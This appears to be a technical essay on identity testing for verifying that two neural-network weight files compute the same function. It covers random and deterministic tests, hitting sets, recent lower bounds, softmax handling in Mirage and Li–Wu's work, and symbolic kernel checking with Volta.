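The lemma assumes that the polynomial is fixed before the point is drawn, so its guarantee fails if the developer learns the point first. A developer who knows that the auditor will test 2x² + 2y² at (3, 5) can add one hidden unit and submit 2x² + 2y² + (x − 3)², which passes. If the auditor uses ten points and the developer knows them, adding a product of ten such factors also works. A developer who knows the prime can add a multiple of it to any coefficient. The test results would look normal, and only a new prime and new points would reveal the difference.

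*Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) describes a protocol in which a protected verifier checks matrix products computed by a less trusted GPU. The verifier first freezes the GPU's answer and ties the input matrices to recorded fingerprints, and only then derives the secret random vectors for Freivalds' check. Later steps may read only the frozen answer, because otherwise the system could verify one product and then use another.

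An auditor can follow the same order with two weight files. The auditor first records a cryptographic hash of each file, then draws the prime and the points, runs the test, and later confirms that the deployed file still has the recorded hash. Points from an earlier audit are no longer secret, so the next release needs new ones.

Some auditors may prefer to compute the prime and the points from the hashes, so that anyone can repeat the test. The developer can then privately try many slightly different networks until one passes. With an error probability of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ per run, this would take around 5 × 10¹³ attempts, which is a lot of computation but could be feasible for small networks. Requiring two runs, each with its own prime and point, raises the number of attempts to more than 10²⁷.

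## Replacing random points with a fixed list of test points

The random test protects an auditor only if the developer cannot predict the prime and the points. A deterministic test would remove this condition. Its most convenient form would be a published list of inputs for a whole class of networks, such that any two networks in the class that agree on the entire list compute the same function. Even a developer who studied the list before training could not pass the test with a network that computes a different function. Anyone could repeat the check years later and get the same verdict, with no probability of error.

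Theorists call such a list a hitting set. For a class of polynomials, this is a finite set of points such that every nonzero polynomial in the class is nonzero at one or more of them. For comparing networks, the class must contain the difference f − g for every pair the auditor might receive.

Any five distinct points are a hitting set for the one-variable polynomials of degree at most 4. For the polynomials of degree at most 8 in 100 variables, a hitting set needs at least as many points as these polynomials have coefficients, which is about 350 billion. This is because requiring a polynomial to be zero at one point puts one linear equation on its coefficients, and with fewer equations than coefficients, some nonzero polynomial satisfies them all. But a network with a few thousand weights can compute only a tiny share of these polynomials, so a much shorter list may be enough for networks.

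### Why short lists exist

A counting argument shows that it is. Take networks with ten squaring layers and 10,000 weights each, and compute modulo p = 2⁶¹ − 1. Two such networks have 20,000 weights between them, so there are at most p²⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible differences. By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, a random point misses any one nonzero difference with probability at most 1024/p, or about 2⁻⁵¹. The probability that at least one nonzero difference escapes all of k random points is then at most

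p²⁰⁰⁰⁰ × (1024/p)ᵏ ≈ 2^(1,220,000 − 51k).

For k = 23,922 this is 2⁻²², about one in four million. Since the probability is below 1, some list of 23,922 points detects every nonzero difference, and in fact almost every list of that length does.

The list could not be much shorter. Suppose the last hidden layer has 1,000 units and the developer knows which 999 points the auditor will use. Changing the 1,000 output weights without changing the output at any of these points means solving 999 linear equations in 1,000 unknowns, which always have a nonzero solution. If the hidden units' outputs are linearly independent functions of the input, the altered network computes a different function and still passes. A public list therefore needs at least as many points as the last layer has independent units, whereas the random test needs one or two.

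A known prime can also be exploited, so each entry in the list should contain its own prime as well as a point. For the earlier network with 1,000 inputs, ten squaring layers of 1,000 units and 8-bit integer weights, a random prime and point together miss a given difference with probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Two such networks have about 20 million weights, or 160 million bits, so by the same calculation a list of about 3.5 million entries catches every difference over the integers.

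None of this identifies a good list. Confirming directly that a particular list of 23,922 points works means checking up to 2^1,220,000 differences. An auditor can draw a list at random, but the list may then fail, although this risk is taken only once for all networks instead of once per audit. Theorists want a construction, meaning an algorithm that writes out the list in polynomial time, together with a proof that the list detects every nonzero difference.

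### Activations that divide

Networks cannot be counted if their weights can be any real or complex numbers. *Erzeugungsgrad, VC-Dimension and Neural Networks with Rational Activation Function* (Pardo and Sebastián, 2025) replaces the count with geometric measures of the set of functions, mainly its dimension, which is at most the number of free weights. It also covers activations of the form p(z)/q(z), where p and q are polynomials of degree at most d.

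Division complicates testing because a rational function has no value where its denominator is zero, and two networks cannot be compared at a point where either is undefined. Pardo and Sebastián therefore use "correct test sequences", a stricter kind of hitting set. A sequence of points is a correct test sequence for a class of rational functions if, for every nonzero f/g in the class, at least one of the points makes both f and g nonzero, so that f/g is defined and nonzero there.

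Rational activations also raise the degree much faster than polynomial ones. Adding fractions requires a common denominator, as in

1/x + 1/(x + 1) = (2x + 1)/(x(x + 1)),

where two denominators of degree 1 become one of degree 2. If a unit adds up to S fractions, the degree can grow by a factor of S, and the activation multiplies it by another d. After ℓ layers, the numerator and the denominator have degree at most (dS)^ℓ. The difference of two networks f₁/g₁ and f₂/g₂ is (f₁g₂ − f₂g₁)/(g₁g₂), and a correct test sequence has to make the product of this numerator and denominator nonzero. Its degree is at most 4(dS)^ℓ.

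For d = 2, S = 64 and three layers, the bound is 4 × 128³ = 8,388,608, whereas three squaring layers without division have degree 8. The random test still works with the larger number. If the networks differ, a single random point modulo 2⁶¹ − 1 gives both denominators nonzero values and reveals the difference, except with probability at most 4 × 10⁻¹². The auditor should carry numerators and denominators through the network separately, as Pardo and Sebastián do in their proof, so that no step divides by zero.

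For a fixed sequence, Pardo and Sebastián need at least 12NS points, where N is the number of units in each network and NS is an upper bound on its number of weights. With N = 200 and S = 64, this is 153,600 points. The coordinates must come from a grid whose size grows with (dS)^ℓ. A random sequence from that grid fails to be a correct test sequence with probability below e⁻ˢ, where s is the total number of free weights in the two networks. For s = 10,000, that is less than 10⁻⁴³⁴². Like the counting argument, the theorem shows that nearly all such sequences work but does not construct one. Pardo and Sebastián leave ReLU networks outside the scope of their work.

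### One hidden layer: run the network on its own weights

For networks with a single hidden layer and activation zᵈ, there is an explicit deterministic test. Such a network computes

q(x) = c₁(a₁·x)ᵈ + … + cₘ(aₘ·x)ᵈ,

where aᵢ is the vector of incoming weights of hidden unit i, cᵢ is its outgoing weight and aᵢ·x is the weighted sum of the inputs. A bias counts as the weight of an extra input. Theorists call this expression a sum of powers of linear forms, and Nitin Saxena published a deterministic polynomial-time identity test for it in 2008. The difference of two such networks has the same form, with the hidden units of both, so the auditor only has to decide whether one such sum is zero everywhere.

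If the weights are real numbers, the auditor only needs to run the difference network on the weight vectors a₁, …, aₘ of that network's hidden units. If all m outputs are zero, the network is zero everywhere.

To see why, multiply each output q(aⱼ) by cⱼ and add the results. The total is the sum of cᵢcⱼ(aᵢ·aⱼ)ᵈ over all pairs i and j. Take the case of two inputs and d = 2, and write the polynomial as q = Ax² + 2Bxy + Cy². Expanding the squares (aᵢ·aⱼ)² and collecting terms turns the total into

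A² + 2B² + C².

This total is zero only if A, B and C are all zero, which makes q the zero polynomial. If q is not zero, the total is positive, so at least one output q(aⱼ) is nonzero. With more inputs or a higher power, the total is still a sum of squares, one for each coefficient of q, each multiplied by a positive factor.

In the earlier comparison of (x + y)² + (x − y)² with 2x² + 2y², the difference network has four hidden units, with weight vectors (1, 1), (1, −1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Its output at (1, 1) is 4 + 0 − 2 − 2 = 0, and its outputs at the other three weight vectors are also zero, so the two networks are equal. With the altered output weights 1.25 and 0.75, the difference is xy, and the four outputs are 1, −1, 0 and 0. Their sum, weighted by the output weights, is 1.25 × 1 + 0.75 × (−1) = 0.5, which matches 2B² for B = ½.

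These points differ for each pair of networks, so they are not a published list, and the auditor needs the weights to find them. However, the auditor does not need to keep the points secret, because a developer who changes the weights to avoid detection also changes the points, and the proof covers every choice of weights.

The test needs exact integer arithmetic, because sums of squares can be zero modulo a prime (1² + 2² = 5 is zero modulo 5). For two squaring networks with 1,000 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and 8-bit integer weights, the outputs have at most about 66 bits. The test takes 2,000 forward passes through the difference network, or about 4 billion multiplications, while the random test takes one pass.

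Another method works modulo any prime above d. Each coefficient of q is a fixed nonzero number times a sum c₁M(a₁) + … + cₘM(aₘ), where M is a product of d inputs, such as x²y when d = 3. There are many such products, but the vectors (M(a₁), …, M(aₘ)) have length m, so at most m of them are linearly independent. The algorithm builds these vectors one degree at a time. In each round, it multiplies each vector it has kept, entry by entry, by the units' weights for each input in turn, then discards any vector that is a linear combination of those it keeps. After d rounds, at most m vectors are left, and q is zero exactly when (c₁, …, cₘ) is orthogonal to all of them.

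Neither method works for deep squaring networks, because units in later layers do not compute powers of linear forms. A fast deterministic test for deep squaring networks would solve the general problem, because squaring units can carry out any multiplication using the identity xy = ½((x + y)² − x² − y²). Pardo and Sebastián note that squaring networks can compute every polynomial.

### What is known for other restricted circuits

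If the degree is a small constant, the auditor can compute every coefficient. For a circuit of size s with n inputs and degree at most d over a fixed finite field, an algorithm by Chukhin and colleagues takes time proportional to s·nᵈ⁻¹, which saves a factor of n over computing every coefficient. It evaluates the circuit only at points with at most d − 1 nonzero coordinates. These tests can miss a product of d different inputs. For example, when d = 2, xy is zero at every point with at most one nonzero coordinate. The algorithm therefore also tests the first derivatives. The derivative of xy with respect to x is y, which is nonzero at (0, 1). It computes all the first derivatives together, using a method of Baur and Strassen that works like backpropagation. The factor nᵈ⁻¹ is 3,072 for degree 2 and an image with 3,072 input values, but 10¹⁴ for degree 8 and 100 inputs.

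The next table adds the main results from *Derandomize PIT one class up*, a survey of the problem current as of August 2026. A "quasi-polynomial" running time is 2 raised to a fixed power of log n, which lies between polynomial and exponential.

| Class | Best deterministic test | Needs the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer with activation zᵈ | polynomial | yes |
| Sum of a fixed number of products of linear functions | polynomial | no |
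| Sum of a fixed number of products of bounded-degree polynomials | quasi-polynomial | no |
| Product of matrices, each depending on one input and each input used once | polynomial | yes |
| The same | n^(O(log n)) | no |
| Any fixed number of alternating levels of sums and products | 2^(O(n^ε)) for every ε > 0 | no |

O(…) omits a constant factor. Even if that constant were 1, n^(log n) would be about 10³⁰ for n = 1,000, so some of these results are impractical. A network with a fixed number of squaring layers belongs in the last row, but it also has a fixed degree, so computing its coefficients already takes only polynomial time. With three layers and 100 inputs, there are still 350 billion coefficients to compute, as noted above. The last row is more useful for activations of high degree.

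AI systems have recently removed randomness from several related problems. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists OpenAI's results of October 2026, which include a proof that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory, a deterministic method for factoring polynomials over prime fields, and an identity test for variables that do not commute. None of the 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science is about identity testing for general circuits with ordinary variables. The small-memory result does not help directly, because nobody knows how to evaluate general circuits in so little memory.

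### Deterministic tests and hard polynomials

The algorithm in the last row of the table came from a proof that certain polynomials need large circuits. In 2004, Valentine Kabanets and Russell Impagliazzo showed that lower bounds on circuit size can lead to deterministic identity tests, and vice versa.

The main example is the permanent. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The permanent of a k × k matrix adds up every product that takes one entry from each row and each column, with no minus signs. Leslie Valiant defined two classes of polynomial families, VP and VNP. VP contains the families whose number of variables, degree and smallest circuit size all grow at most polynomially. VNP contains the families obtained by summing polynomials in VP over all 0/1 values of some of their variables, which can mean exponentially many terms.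 The determinant is in VP, and the permanent is in VNP. In characteristic 2, 1 + 1 = 0, so the permanent equals the determinant. In any other characteristic, the permanent is among the hardest polynomials in VNP and has polynomial-size circuits only if VP = VNP.

**From a fast test to a lower bound.** In the refined form of the theorem that Chukhin and colleagues give, a fast deterministic identity test would imply at least one of two lower bounds. Either the permanent has no polynomial-size arithmetic circuits, or some problem in NEXP (the exponential-time counterpart of NP) has no polynomial-size Boolean circuits. The test need not run in polynomial time, since a nondeterministic subexponential-time test is enough.

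The proof assumes that both statements are false. The permanent then has small circuits, so one can guess a circuit for each matrix size up to k and check the guesses with the identity test. The circuit for size k must equal the expansion along the first row, in which each entry multiplies the permanent of the matrix left after deleting that entry's row and column. Starting from size 1, these identities guarantee that every circuit is correct. Permanents can count the solutions of NP problems, so guessing and checking can do this counting in subexponential time. NEXP problems also have small Boolean circuits under the assumption, and an earlier theorem then reduces all of NEXP to such counting. Guessing and checking would therefore solve every NEXP problem in subexponential time, which contradicts a theorem that guessing algorithms can solve more problems when given more time.

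**From a hard polynomial to a list of points.** Let P be a polynomial in m variables that has no small circuits, and let C be a small circuit with n inputs that we want to test. The construction introduces about m² new variables and picks n groups of m of them, so that any two groups share at most log₂ n variables. It then replaces the i-th input of C with P applied to the i-th group. The result depends only on the new variables, which are far fewer than n if m is small enough.

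If C is nonzero, the result is nonzero too. Suppose it were zero, and replace the inputs one at a time. At some step, replacing an input xᵢ with P turns a nonzero polynomial into zero. Fix every variable outside the i-th group, and every input not yet replaced except xᵢ, at constants that keep the polynomial nonzero before this step. Each earlier copy of P then depends on at most log₂ n variables, so it has at most n terms if no variable in P appears squared. The remaining circuit is small and becomes zero when xᵢ = P, so xᵢ − P is a factor of the polynomial it computes. Erich Kaltofen proved that the factors of a low-degree polynomial with a small circuit also have small circuits. So P would have a small circuit, which contradicts the choice of P.

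The last step of the test runs each new variable through D + 1 values, where D is the degree of the resulting polynomial. The corresponding inputs of C form a hitting set because the construction depends on the size and degree of C but not on its weights.

### What the 2026 proofs change

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, both with versions for the proof checker Lean. The proofs settle a conjecture that Valiant made in 1979, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* recounts. Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent of a k × k matrix requires circuits of size 2^(Ω((log k)^(4/3))), where Ω hides a positive constant factor. According to Computational Complexity, the proof has two cases. One uses a rank argument, and the other uses diagonalization, which constructs an object that differs from every candidate. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve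 been drinking wine in my kitchen* that OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3.

These bounds grow only slightly faster than polynomials. If the hidden constant is 1, the bound 2^((log₂ k)^(4/3)) equals k² at k = 256 and reaches k⁴ only at k = 2⁶⁴.

The permanent can now serve as the hard polynomial P. The running time below is inferred by combining the new bound with the 2004 construction, whose conditions need checking.

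The permanent has k² variables and degree k, no variable appears squared in it, and known formulas compute it in roughly 2ᵏ operations, so it can serve as P. The new bound covers all fields of characteristic other than 2, including the rational numbers. Kaltofen's theorem requires the degree of the circuit C to be at most polynomial in its size. Ten squaring layers, with degree 1024, cause no difficulty, but the inference does not cover families of networks whose number of squaring layers grows faster than log n, such as networks with as many layers as inputs.

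The lower bound must also hold at the matrix size that the construction uses. If it holds for every sufficiently large k, as Ω normally means, the test works for all large n. If it held only for infinitely many k, the test would be guaranteed only for matching values of n, though each hard size would still cover a range of larger sizes because a smaller permanent is a special case of a larger one.

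Suppose C has size and degree polynomial in n. A small circuit for the permanent would then have size at most nᵇ for some constant b, so the construction works if

c(log k)^(4/3) > b·log n,

where c is the constant in the lower bound. It is enough to make log k a large multiple of (log n)^(3/4). The number of new variables is about m² = k⁴, which is 2^(O((log n)^(3/4))). Each takes polynomially many values, so the total number of points, and with it the running time, is

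2^(2^(O((log n)^(3/4)))).

This is smaller than 2^(n^ε) for every ε > 0, because (log n)^(3/4) grows more slowly than ε·log n. If this inference is right, deterministic testing no longer takes exponential time for circuits of polynomial degree.

But the running time still exceeds every polynomial and quasi-polynomial bound. If all hidden constants are 1 and n = 65,536, then log₂ n = 16 and 16^(3/4) = 8, so the test takes 2²⁵⁶ steps. An n³-step algorithm would take 2⁴⁸.

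A stronger lower bound would shorten the list, but no lower bound for the permanent can make its length polynomial. The permanent has circuits of size about 2ᵏ, so k must be at least proportional to log n. The construction then has at least about (log n)² variables, and even two values per variable give 2^((log n)²) points.

### Does the old obstacle still stand?

For two decades, researchers also used the Kabanets–Impagliazzo theorem to explain why nobody had found a fast deterministic test. Such a test would have proved one of two lower bounds, and both seemed out of reach. *Derandomize PIT one class up* still gives this as the obstacle.

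One of the two lower bounds has now been proved, so a fast deterministic test, which would imply at least one of them, would no longer prove anything new through this theorem. We can infer that the original obstacle is gone, at least for tests that read the weights. The same applies to a recent refinement by Chukhin and colleagues, who showed that improving their constant-degree algorithm by a factor of n^ε would prove either a very strong Boolean lower bound or an arithmetic one above n^(1 + δ) for some δ > 0. The best known arithmetic bound for an explicit polynomial was then about n·log n, but in odd characteristic the lower bound for the permanent now exceeds every fixed power of its number of variables.

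Published lists still face an obstacle, because an algorithm that wrote them out in polynomial time would also produce an explicit polynomial that needs circuits of exponential size. That is much more than the November proofs show for the permanent. Suppose the algorithm writes out a hitting set of nᵇ points for all circuits of size n. Consider polynomials in v = b·log₂ n + 1 variables in which no variable appears squared. They have 2ᵛ = 2nᵇ coefficients, more than there are points, so some nonzero polynomial of this kind is zero on the whole list. Linear algebra finds it in time polynomial in n. No circuit of size n computes this polynomial, since the hitting set would then contain a point where it is nonzero, and n is exponential in v.

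Removing an obstacle also does not provide an algorithm, but two known results suggest how one might be found. A polynomial-size hitting set for circuits with four alternating levels of sums and products would give a quasi-polynomial-size hitting set for all of VP. Hitting sets only slightly better than trivial ones for very small circuits would lead, step by step, to nearly complete derandomization.

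### What an auditor should use

An auditor who can ensure that the test points are really drawn at random does not need a deterministic test. For the network with ten squaring layers and 8-bit weights, two runs of the random test have an error probability below 10⁻²⁷, while the fixed list would have 3.5 million test points.

If the auditor and the developer do not trust each other to pick the points, they can pick them together. After both network files are frozen, each side chooses a random number and publishes a cryptographic hash of it. Both sides then reveal their numbers and combine them, for example by adding them modulo a large number, and the result determines the primes and points. As long as one side chose at random and kept its number secret until both hashes were public, neither side can control the result. A side that dislikes the result could refuse to reveal its number, so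 the rules should count a refusal by the developer as a failed test.

For networks with one hidden layer and activation zᵈ, running the difference network on its own weight vectors shows with certainty, and without randomness, whether the two networks compute the same function. For deeper networks, an organisation that wants a permanent public list can draw one at random in front of witnesses. Without witnesses, whoever chooses the points could pick them to miss a particular difference, and no practical check would reveal it. In the example with 10,000 weights per network, an honestly drawn list of 23,922 points misses at least one difference modulo p with probability at most 2⁻²², and one more point reduces this bound to 2⁻⁷³.

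## Testing networks that contain exponentials, such as softmax attention

Chat models fall outside the tests described so far mainly because of softmax, the function that turns a list of scores into positive weights adding up to 1. For two scores x and y, the first weight is

e^x / (e^x + e^y).

No polynomial equals e^x, and e^x has no direct meaning in a finite field because the number e has no counterpart modulo p. *Mirage* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a remedy built into a compiler of the same name, which searches for faster ways to run parts of a neural network. *Identity Testing for Circuits with Exponentiation Gates*, by Jiatu Li and Mengdi Wu, who also worked on Mirage, analyses how reliable this remedy is.

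### Two primes instead of one

For checking identities, the value of e matters less than the law e^x·e^y = e^(x+y). So we can replace e with a number ω and compute its powers modulo p, as long as the law still holds.

The identity ωˣ·ωʸ = ωˣ⁺ʸ does not hold if we also reduce the exponents modulo p. Take p = 23, ω = 2, x = 14 and y = 12. The product 2¹⁴·2¹² is 2²⁶, which is 16 modulo 23. But x + y = 26 is 3 modulo 23, and 2³ = 8. The powers of 2 modulo 23 repeat every 11 steps, because 2¹¹ = 2048 = 89 × 23 + 1, so we have to take the exponents modulo 11.

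Mirage therefore uses two primes p and q such that q divides p − 1. This guarantees a number ω of order q, meaning that ω^q = 1 modulo p and no smaller positive power of ω is 1. The program computes exponents modulo q and everything else modulo p. With q = 11, p = 23, ω = 2, x = 3 and y = 9:

- 2³ = 8 and 2⁹ = 512, which is 6 modulo 23, so the product is 48, or 2 modulo 23.
- x + y = 12, which is 1 modulo 11, and 2¹ = 2.

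An input can appear both inside and outside an exponent, as in x·e^x, so the test gives each input two random values, one modulo p and one modulo q. Additions, multiplications and divisions act on the two values separately. An exponential maps the value v modulo q to ω^v modulo p, and its result has no value modulo q.

Softmax for the scores 3 and 9 becomes 8/(8 + 6). Dividing by 14 modulo 23 is the same as multiplying by 5, so the first weight is 8 × 5 = 40, or 17 modulo 23. Most software first subtracts the largest score from every score to keep the exponentials small. Over the reals, this leaves the weights unchanged because it divides the numerator and the denominator by the same number. Here, subtracting 9 modulo 11 turns the scores into 5 and 0, and the first weight is again 9/(9 + 1) = 17. A faulty program that subtracts 9 only from the first score gets 9/(9 + 6) = 19, so the test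 rejects it.

Scores in a finite field have no maximum, but the two formulas agree whatever number we subtract, so the test can subtract a random number instead.

### Which functions the test covers

Li and Wu work with sums of the form

f₁·exp(g₁/h₁) + … + fₖ·exp(gₖ/hₖ),

where exp(z) means e^z and all the f, g and h are polynomials with integer coefficients. They call the number of terms k the width. The degree d bounds the degrees of the polynomials, and the weight w bounds the size of their coefficients. The test covers every ratio of two such sums. Any circuit of additions, multiplications, divisions and exponentials computes such a ratio, provided that no path from an input to an output passes through more than one exponential. The ratio can be exponentially larger than the circuit, but for attention it stays small.

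An attention block receives a query, a key and a value for each of n positions in a text. The score sᵢₗ is the inner product of query i and key l, divided by √D, where D is the length of a query. Coordinate j of the output at position i is

(V₁ⱼ·exp(sᵢ₁) + … + Vₙⱼ·exp(sᵢₙ)) / (exp(sᵢ₁) + … + exp(sᵢₙ)),

where Vₗⱼ is coordinate j of value l. The numerator and the denominator each have n terms, and the scores have degree 2, so the block has width n and degree 2. For D = 64, √D is 8. If √D is not an integer, a fraction can stand in for it, as the floating-point constant in the deployed code already does.

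In a trained model, fixed weight matrices compute the queries, keys and values from the block's input, and the degree is still 2, so the test can also compare two weight files for the same block. It accepts a copy with the query matrix doubled and the key matrix halved, because each score stays the same. It also accepts a copy that adds a constant vector to all keys, because this changes all scores of a given query by the same amount.

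The class also includes the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and the gated layers built from it, which have width 2. It excludes ReLU and also square roots, which many language models use to normalize their activations, although Mirage supports a square root operator. If two programs divide by the root of the same quantity, a test can replace that root with a new random variable r. For example, dividing by r before or after a matrix multiplication gives the same result for every nonzero r.

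### Why a transformer must be tested in pieces

In a transformer with two attention layers, the second softmax takes exponentials of numbers that already contain exponentials, as in e^(e^x). The result of the first exponential is known only modulo p, but the input to the second must be known modulo q. There is no consistent way to convert between them, because numbers that are equal modulo p can differ modulo q. For example, 2 and 25 are equal modulo 23 but leave remainders 2 and 3 modulo 11. A chain of three primes such as 5, 11 and 23, where each divides the next minus one, would allow a second level of exponentials, but Li and Wu's theorem does not cover this case. Even a single transformer layer has nested exponentials if its attention feeds into a sigmoid gate.

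An auditor can instead cut both models at the same places and compare them piece by piece. If the models compute different functions, at least one pair of pieces does too, and the probability that all pairs pass is at most the probability that this pair passes. Adding more layers therefore doesn't weaken the guarantee.

Passing a piecewise test is evidence that two models are equal, but equal models can also fail it. Suppose the first piece of one model doubles its outputs and the second piece halves its inputs, while the other model does neither. The models are equal, but both pairs of pieces differ. Reordering the numbers that pass from one piece to the next has the same effect. Two pieces can also differ only on inputs that the preceding piece never produces.

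The number of positions n must also be fixed in advance. For transformers that read inputs of any length, equality is undecidable in general.

### The test and its guarantee

Li and Wu first consider an ideal tester that can learn whether the difference of two circuits is exactly zero at a chosen rational point. This tester needs only one random point: if each coordinate is drawn from a finite set S of rational numbers, it misses a nonzero difference of width k and degree d with probability at most 8dk²/|S|. The proof uses the fact that the difference at a rational point is a weighted sum of powers of e. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma ensures that, for most choices of the point, the exponents are distinct rational numbers and the coefficients are nonzero. The Lindemann–Weierstrass theorem from number theory then implies that the sum is not zero.

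Nobody knows an efficient way to implement this ideal tester, and in floating point it could both accept networks that differ and reject networks that are equivalent. Li and Wu therefore define queries over the two finite fields. A query takes one value modulo p and one modulo q for each input, along with a choice of ω, and returns the circuit's output modulo p, or "undefined" if the computation divides by zero. The algorithm works like the random test for polynomial networks, except that it also draws ω at random from the q numbers whose q-th power is 1 modulo p, and it accepts an undefined result as well as zero.

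The softmax denominator is never zero over the reals, but it can be zero in a finite field, which leaves the result undefined. For the scores 0, 2 and 6, the denominator in our small field is 1 + 4 + 18 = 23, which is zero. An auditor would then draw new values.

Two circuits that are equal over the reals pass for every choice of primes and random values, so the test is perfectly complete.

Its soundness is much weaker. Let C be a difference network of width k, degree d and weight w that is not zero everywhere, and let q be greater than 2(kw)². The theorem guarantees that one run accepts C with probability at most

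8dk⁴/q + q^(−1/(k² − 1)).

The second term is close to 1 unless k is very small. It arises because finite fields have no counterpart of the Lindemann–Weierstrass theorem. Once the input values are fixed, the output is a sum β₁ω^α₁ + … + βₖω^αₖ, and we need to know how many choices of ω make it zero. As before, the degree bounds this number, but here the degree can be nearly as large as q.

The proof lowers the degree by multiplying all exponents by the same number modulo q, which rearranges the possible values of ω without changing how many are roots. For example, with q = 11, the degree of z⁷ − 8 allows up to seven roots. Multiplying the exponent by 8 gives 56, which is 1 modulo 11, so z⁷ − 8 has only one root, just like z − 8. Its root is z = 4, because 4⁷ = 8 modulo 23. With more terms, one multiplier has to make all the exponents small at once, and the result gets worse as k grows.

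For two attention programs that take queries, keys and values for 32 positions, subtracting one program's fraction from the other's gives a numerator with up to 32² = 1,024 terms. With q near 2⁶¹, the theorem guarantees only about a 0.003% chance of detecting a difference in one run, so reducing the chance of missing a difference to one in a million takes about 420,000 runs.

An auditor can do better by keeping numerators and denominators separate. Softmax denominators are always positive over the reals, so the auditor only needs to test whether the numerator of the difference is zero. For a single sum, Li and Wu prove the bound 3dk²/q + q^(−1/(k−1)), which gives a 4% chance of detection per run, so about 335 runs are enough.

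### What is conjectured, and what a random p adds

Li and Wu conjecture that the true error is much smaller. They propose that, for some constants ε and δ below 1 and all sufficiently large p and q, a nonzero polynomial with at most q^δ terms is zero for at most εq of the q possible values of ω. If so, a single run catches a difference with at least some constant probability, however many terms the difference has, up to q^δ. If ε were ½, about 20 runs would reduce the error to one in a million. The evidence is numerical, as experimenters have found it hard to construct polynomials with few terms and many roots over prime fields. In *Roots of Sparse Polynomials over a Finite Field* (2016), Kelley makes the related conjecture that, under a condition on the exponents, a polynomial with t terms has only about t·log p nonzero roots.

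Malavolta and Rosen (2026) prove part of the conjecture in *Uncertainty Principles for the Number Theoretic Transform*. For each fixed q and all but finitely many p, a nonzero polynomial with k terms is zero for at most k − 1 values of ω. This bound is stronger than the conjecture requires, but the proof works only when p exceeds roughly q^(q²). Even for q = 113, such a p has about 87,000 bits.

Their more useful result is for a test that also draws p at random, from the primes up to q⁴ that leave remainder 1 when divided by q. The reasoning is similar to that for random primes in the polynomial test. For a fixed sum with integer coefficients and fewer than q terms, the primes that allow an accidental cancellation all divide a single nonzero integer. There are at most (q − 1)·log₂(kw) of them, out of more than q³/(32 ln q) available primes. The probability of missing a difference falls to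 about dk²/q.

The table compares the bounds for one run on two attention programs, with q near 2⁶¹.

| Choice of primes | Status | Miss probability, 32 positions | Miss probability, 4,096 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| p and q fixed | proved | 0.96 | no guarantee |
| p and q fixed | conjectured | a constant below 1 | a constant below 1 |
| q fixed, p random | proved for infinitely many q | 10⁻¹² | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ |

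The restriction to infinitely many q matters because Malavolta and Rosen do not show that any particular q has enough suitable primes below q⁴. The usual estimate of how primes are distributed gives about eight times as many as the proof needs, so assuming that a chosen q has enough is mild. The primes p have up to 244 bits and fit in four 64-bit words. Trained weights make w larger, and q must exceed 2kw, so comparing two weight files may require a larger q than comparing two programs.

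### How Mirage uses the test

Mirage is a superoptimizer, a compiler that searches through many possible programs instead of applying a fixed list of improvements. It cuts a model into small subprograms that the test can handle and generates candidate replacements for each. It compares each candidate with the original subprogram and keeps the fastest that passes. The weight matrices are inputs to these subprograms, and the test assigns them random values too, so it checks whether a rewrite is valid for all weights, not whether two trained models agree.

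One program that Mirage rewrote applies LoRA, a fine-tuning method that adds the product of two thin matrices B and A to a weight matrix W. The original computes WX + BAX with three matrix multiplications and an addition. Mirage places W and B side by side, stacks X on top of AX, and multiplies the two combined matrices. The result is the same for all W, A, B and X, and the new program runs 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast.

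Wu and colleagues evaluated Mirage on six building blocks from models such as LLaMA-3-70B and Falcon-7B. The new programs were 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast as the best existing ones on Nvidia's A100 and H100 processors, and whole models ran 1.1 to 1.9 times as fast as in PyTorch. Mirage also found FlashAttention, a fast attention program that experts had designed by hand. A search, including its equivalence tests, takes up to four hours. The search for a normalization layer followed by a matrix multiplication took 11 to 28 seconds, depending on the maximum size allowed for candidate programs.

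To make the test fast, Mirage uses the small primes p = 227 and q = 113 and runs the test only once per candidate, comparing every element of the output. These settings have no useful proven guarantee, because the theorem that Wu and colleagues state requires dk⁴ < q. For degree d = 2 and q = 113, that allows at most k = 2 terms, while the difference between two attention programs on just two positions can have four.

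Mirage draws ω from all 113 numbers whose 113th power is 1, including 1 itself. When ω = 1, every exponential equals 1, so all positions get the same attention weight and the test cannot detect any error in the scores. This happens in about 0.9% of runs. An auditor should exclude ω = 1, use much larger primes and repeat the test. Wu and colleagues report observing no wrong acceptances in practice. They consider the quick test sufficient for the search and plan a stricter check of the best program at the end.

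### Checking code with symbols instead of random numbers

Other systems compare programs as formulas. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) presents Volta, which compares kernels, the small programs that run on a GPU. Volta runs the low-level code of both kernels with symbols in place of numbers to get a formula for every output element. It then decides whether the formulas are equal.

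Their main example compares the ordinary softmax with the version in FlashAttention, which reads the scores one at a time. That version keeps a running maximum and a running sum, and whenever the maximum rises from M to M′, it multiplies the sum by e^(M − M′). For four scores, the final sum is a nested expression with three successive maxima. It looks nothing like e^x₀ + e^x₁ + e^x₂ + e^x₃, but Volta proves that the two versions give the same output. Driscoll and colleagues also prove that an algorithm can always decide, with no probability of error, whether a sum of terms p·e^h is zero everywhere, when all the p and h are polynomials.

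Volta also detects data races, errors in which the result depends on the order in which parallel threads run. Ordinary tests can miss a race because it may show up only in rare runs or on other hardware. The evaluation included kernels for convolution, matrix multiplication and attention, some written by human programmers, some by compilers and some by language models. Each comparison took less than three minutes.

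Volta places strict restrictions on the code it compares and checks most of them itself. The code must fix the sizes of all arrays, the number of threads and the outcome of every branch before it reads any data. This excludes the sorting step that selects experts in mixture-of-experts models, which send each word to only a few of their subnetworks. Volta compares one block of threads at a time, and in the evaluation Driscoll and colleagues checked only the first block of each kernel, since the others run the same code on other parts of the data.

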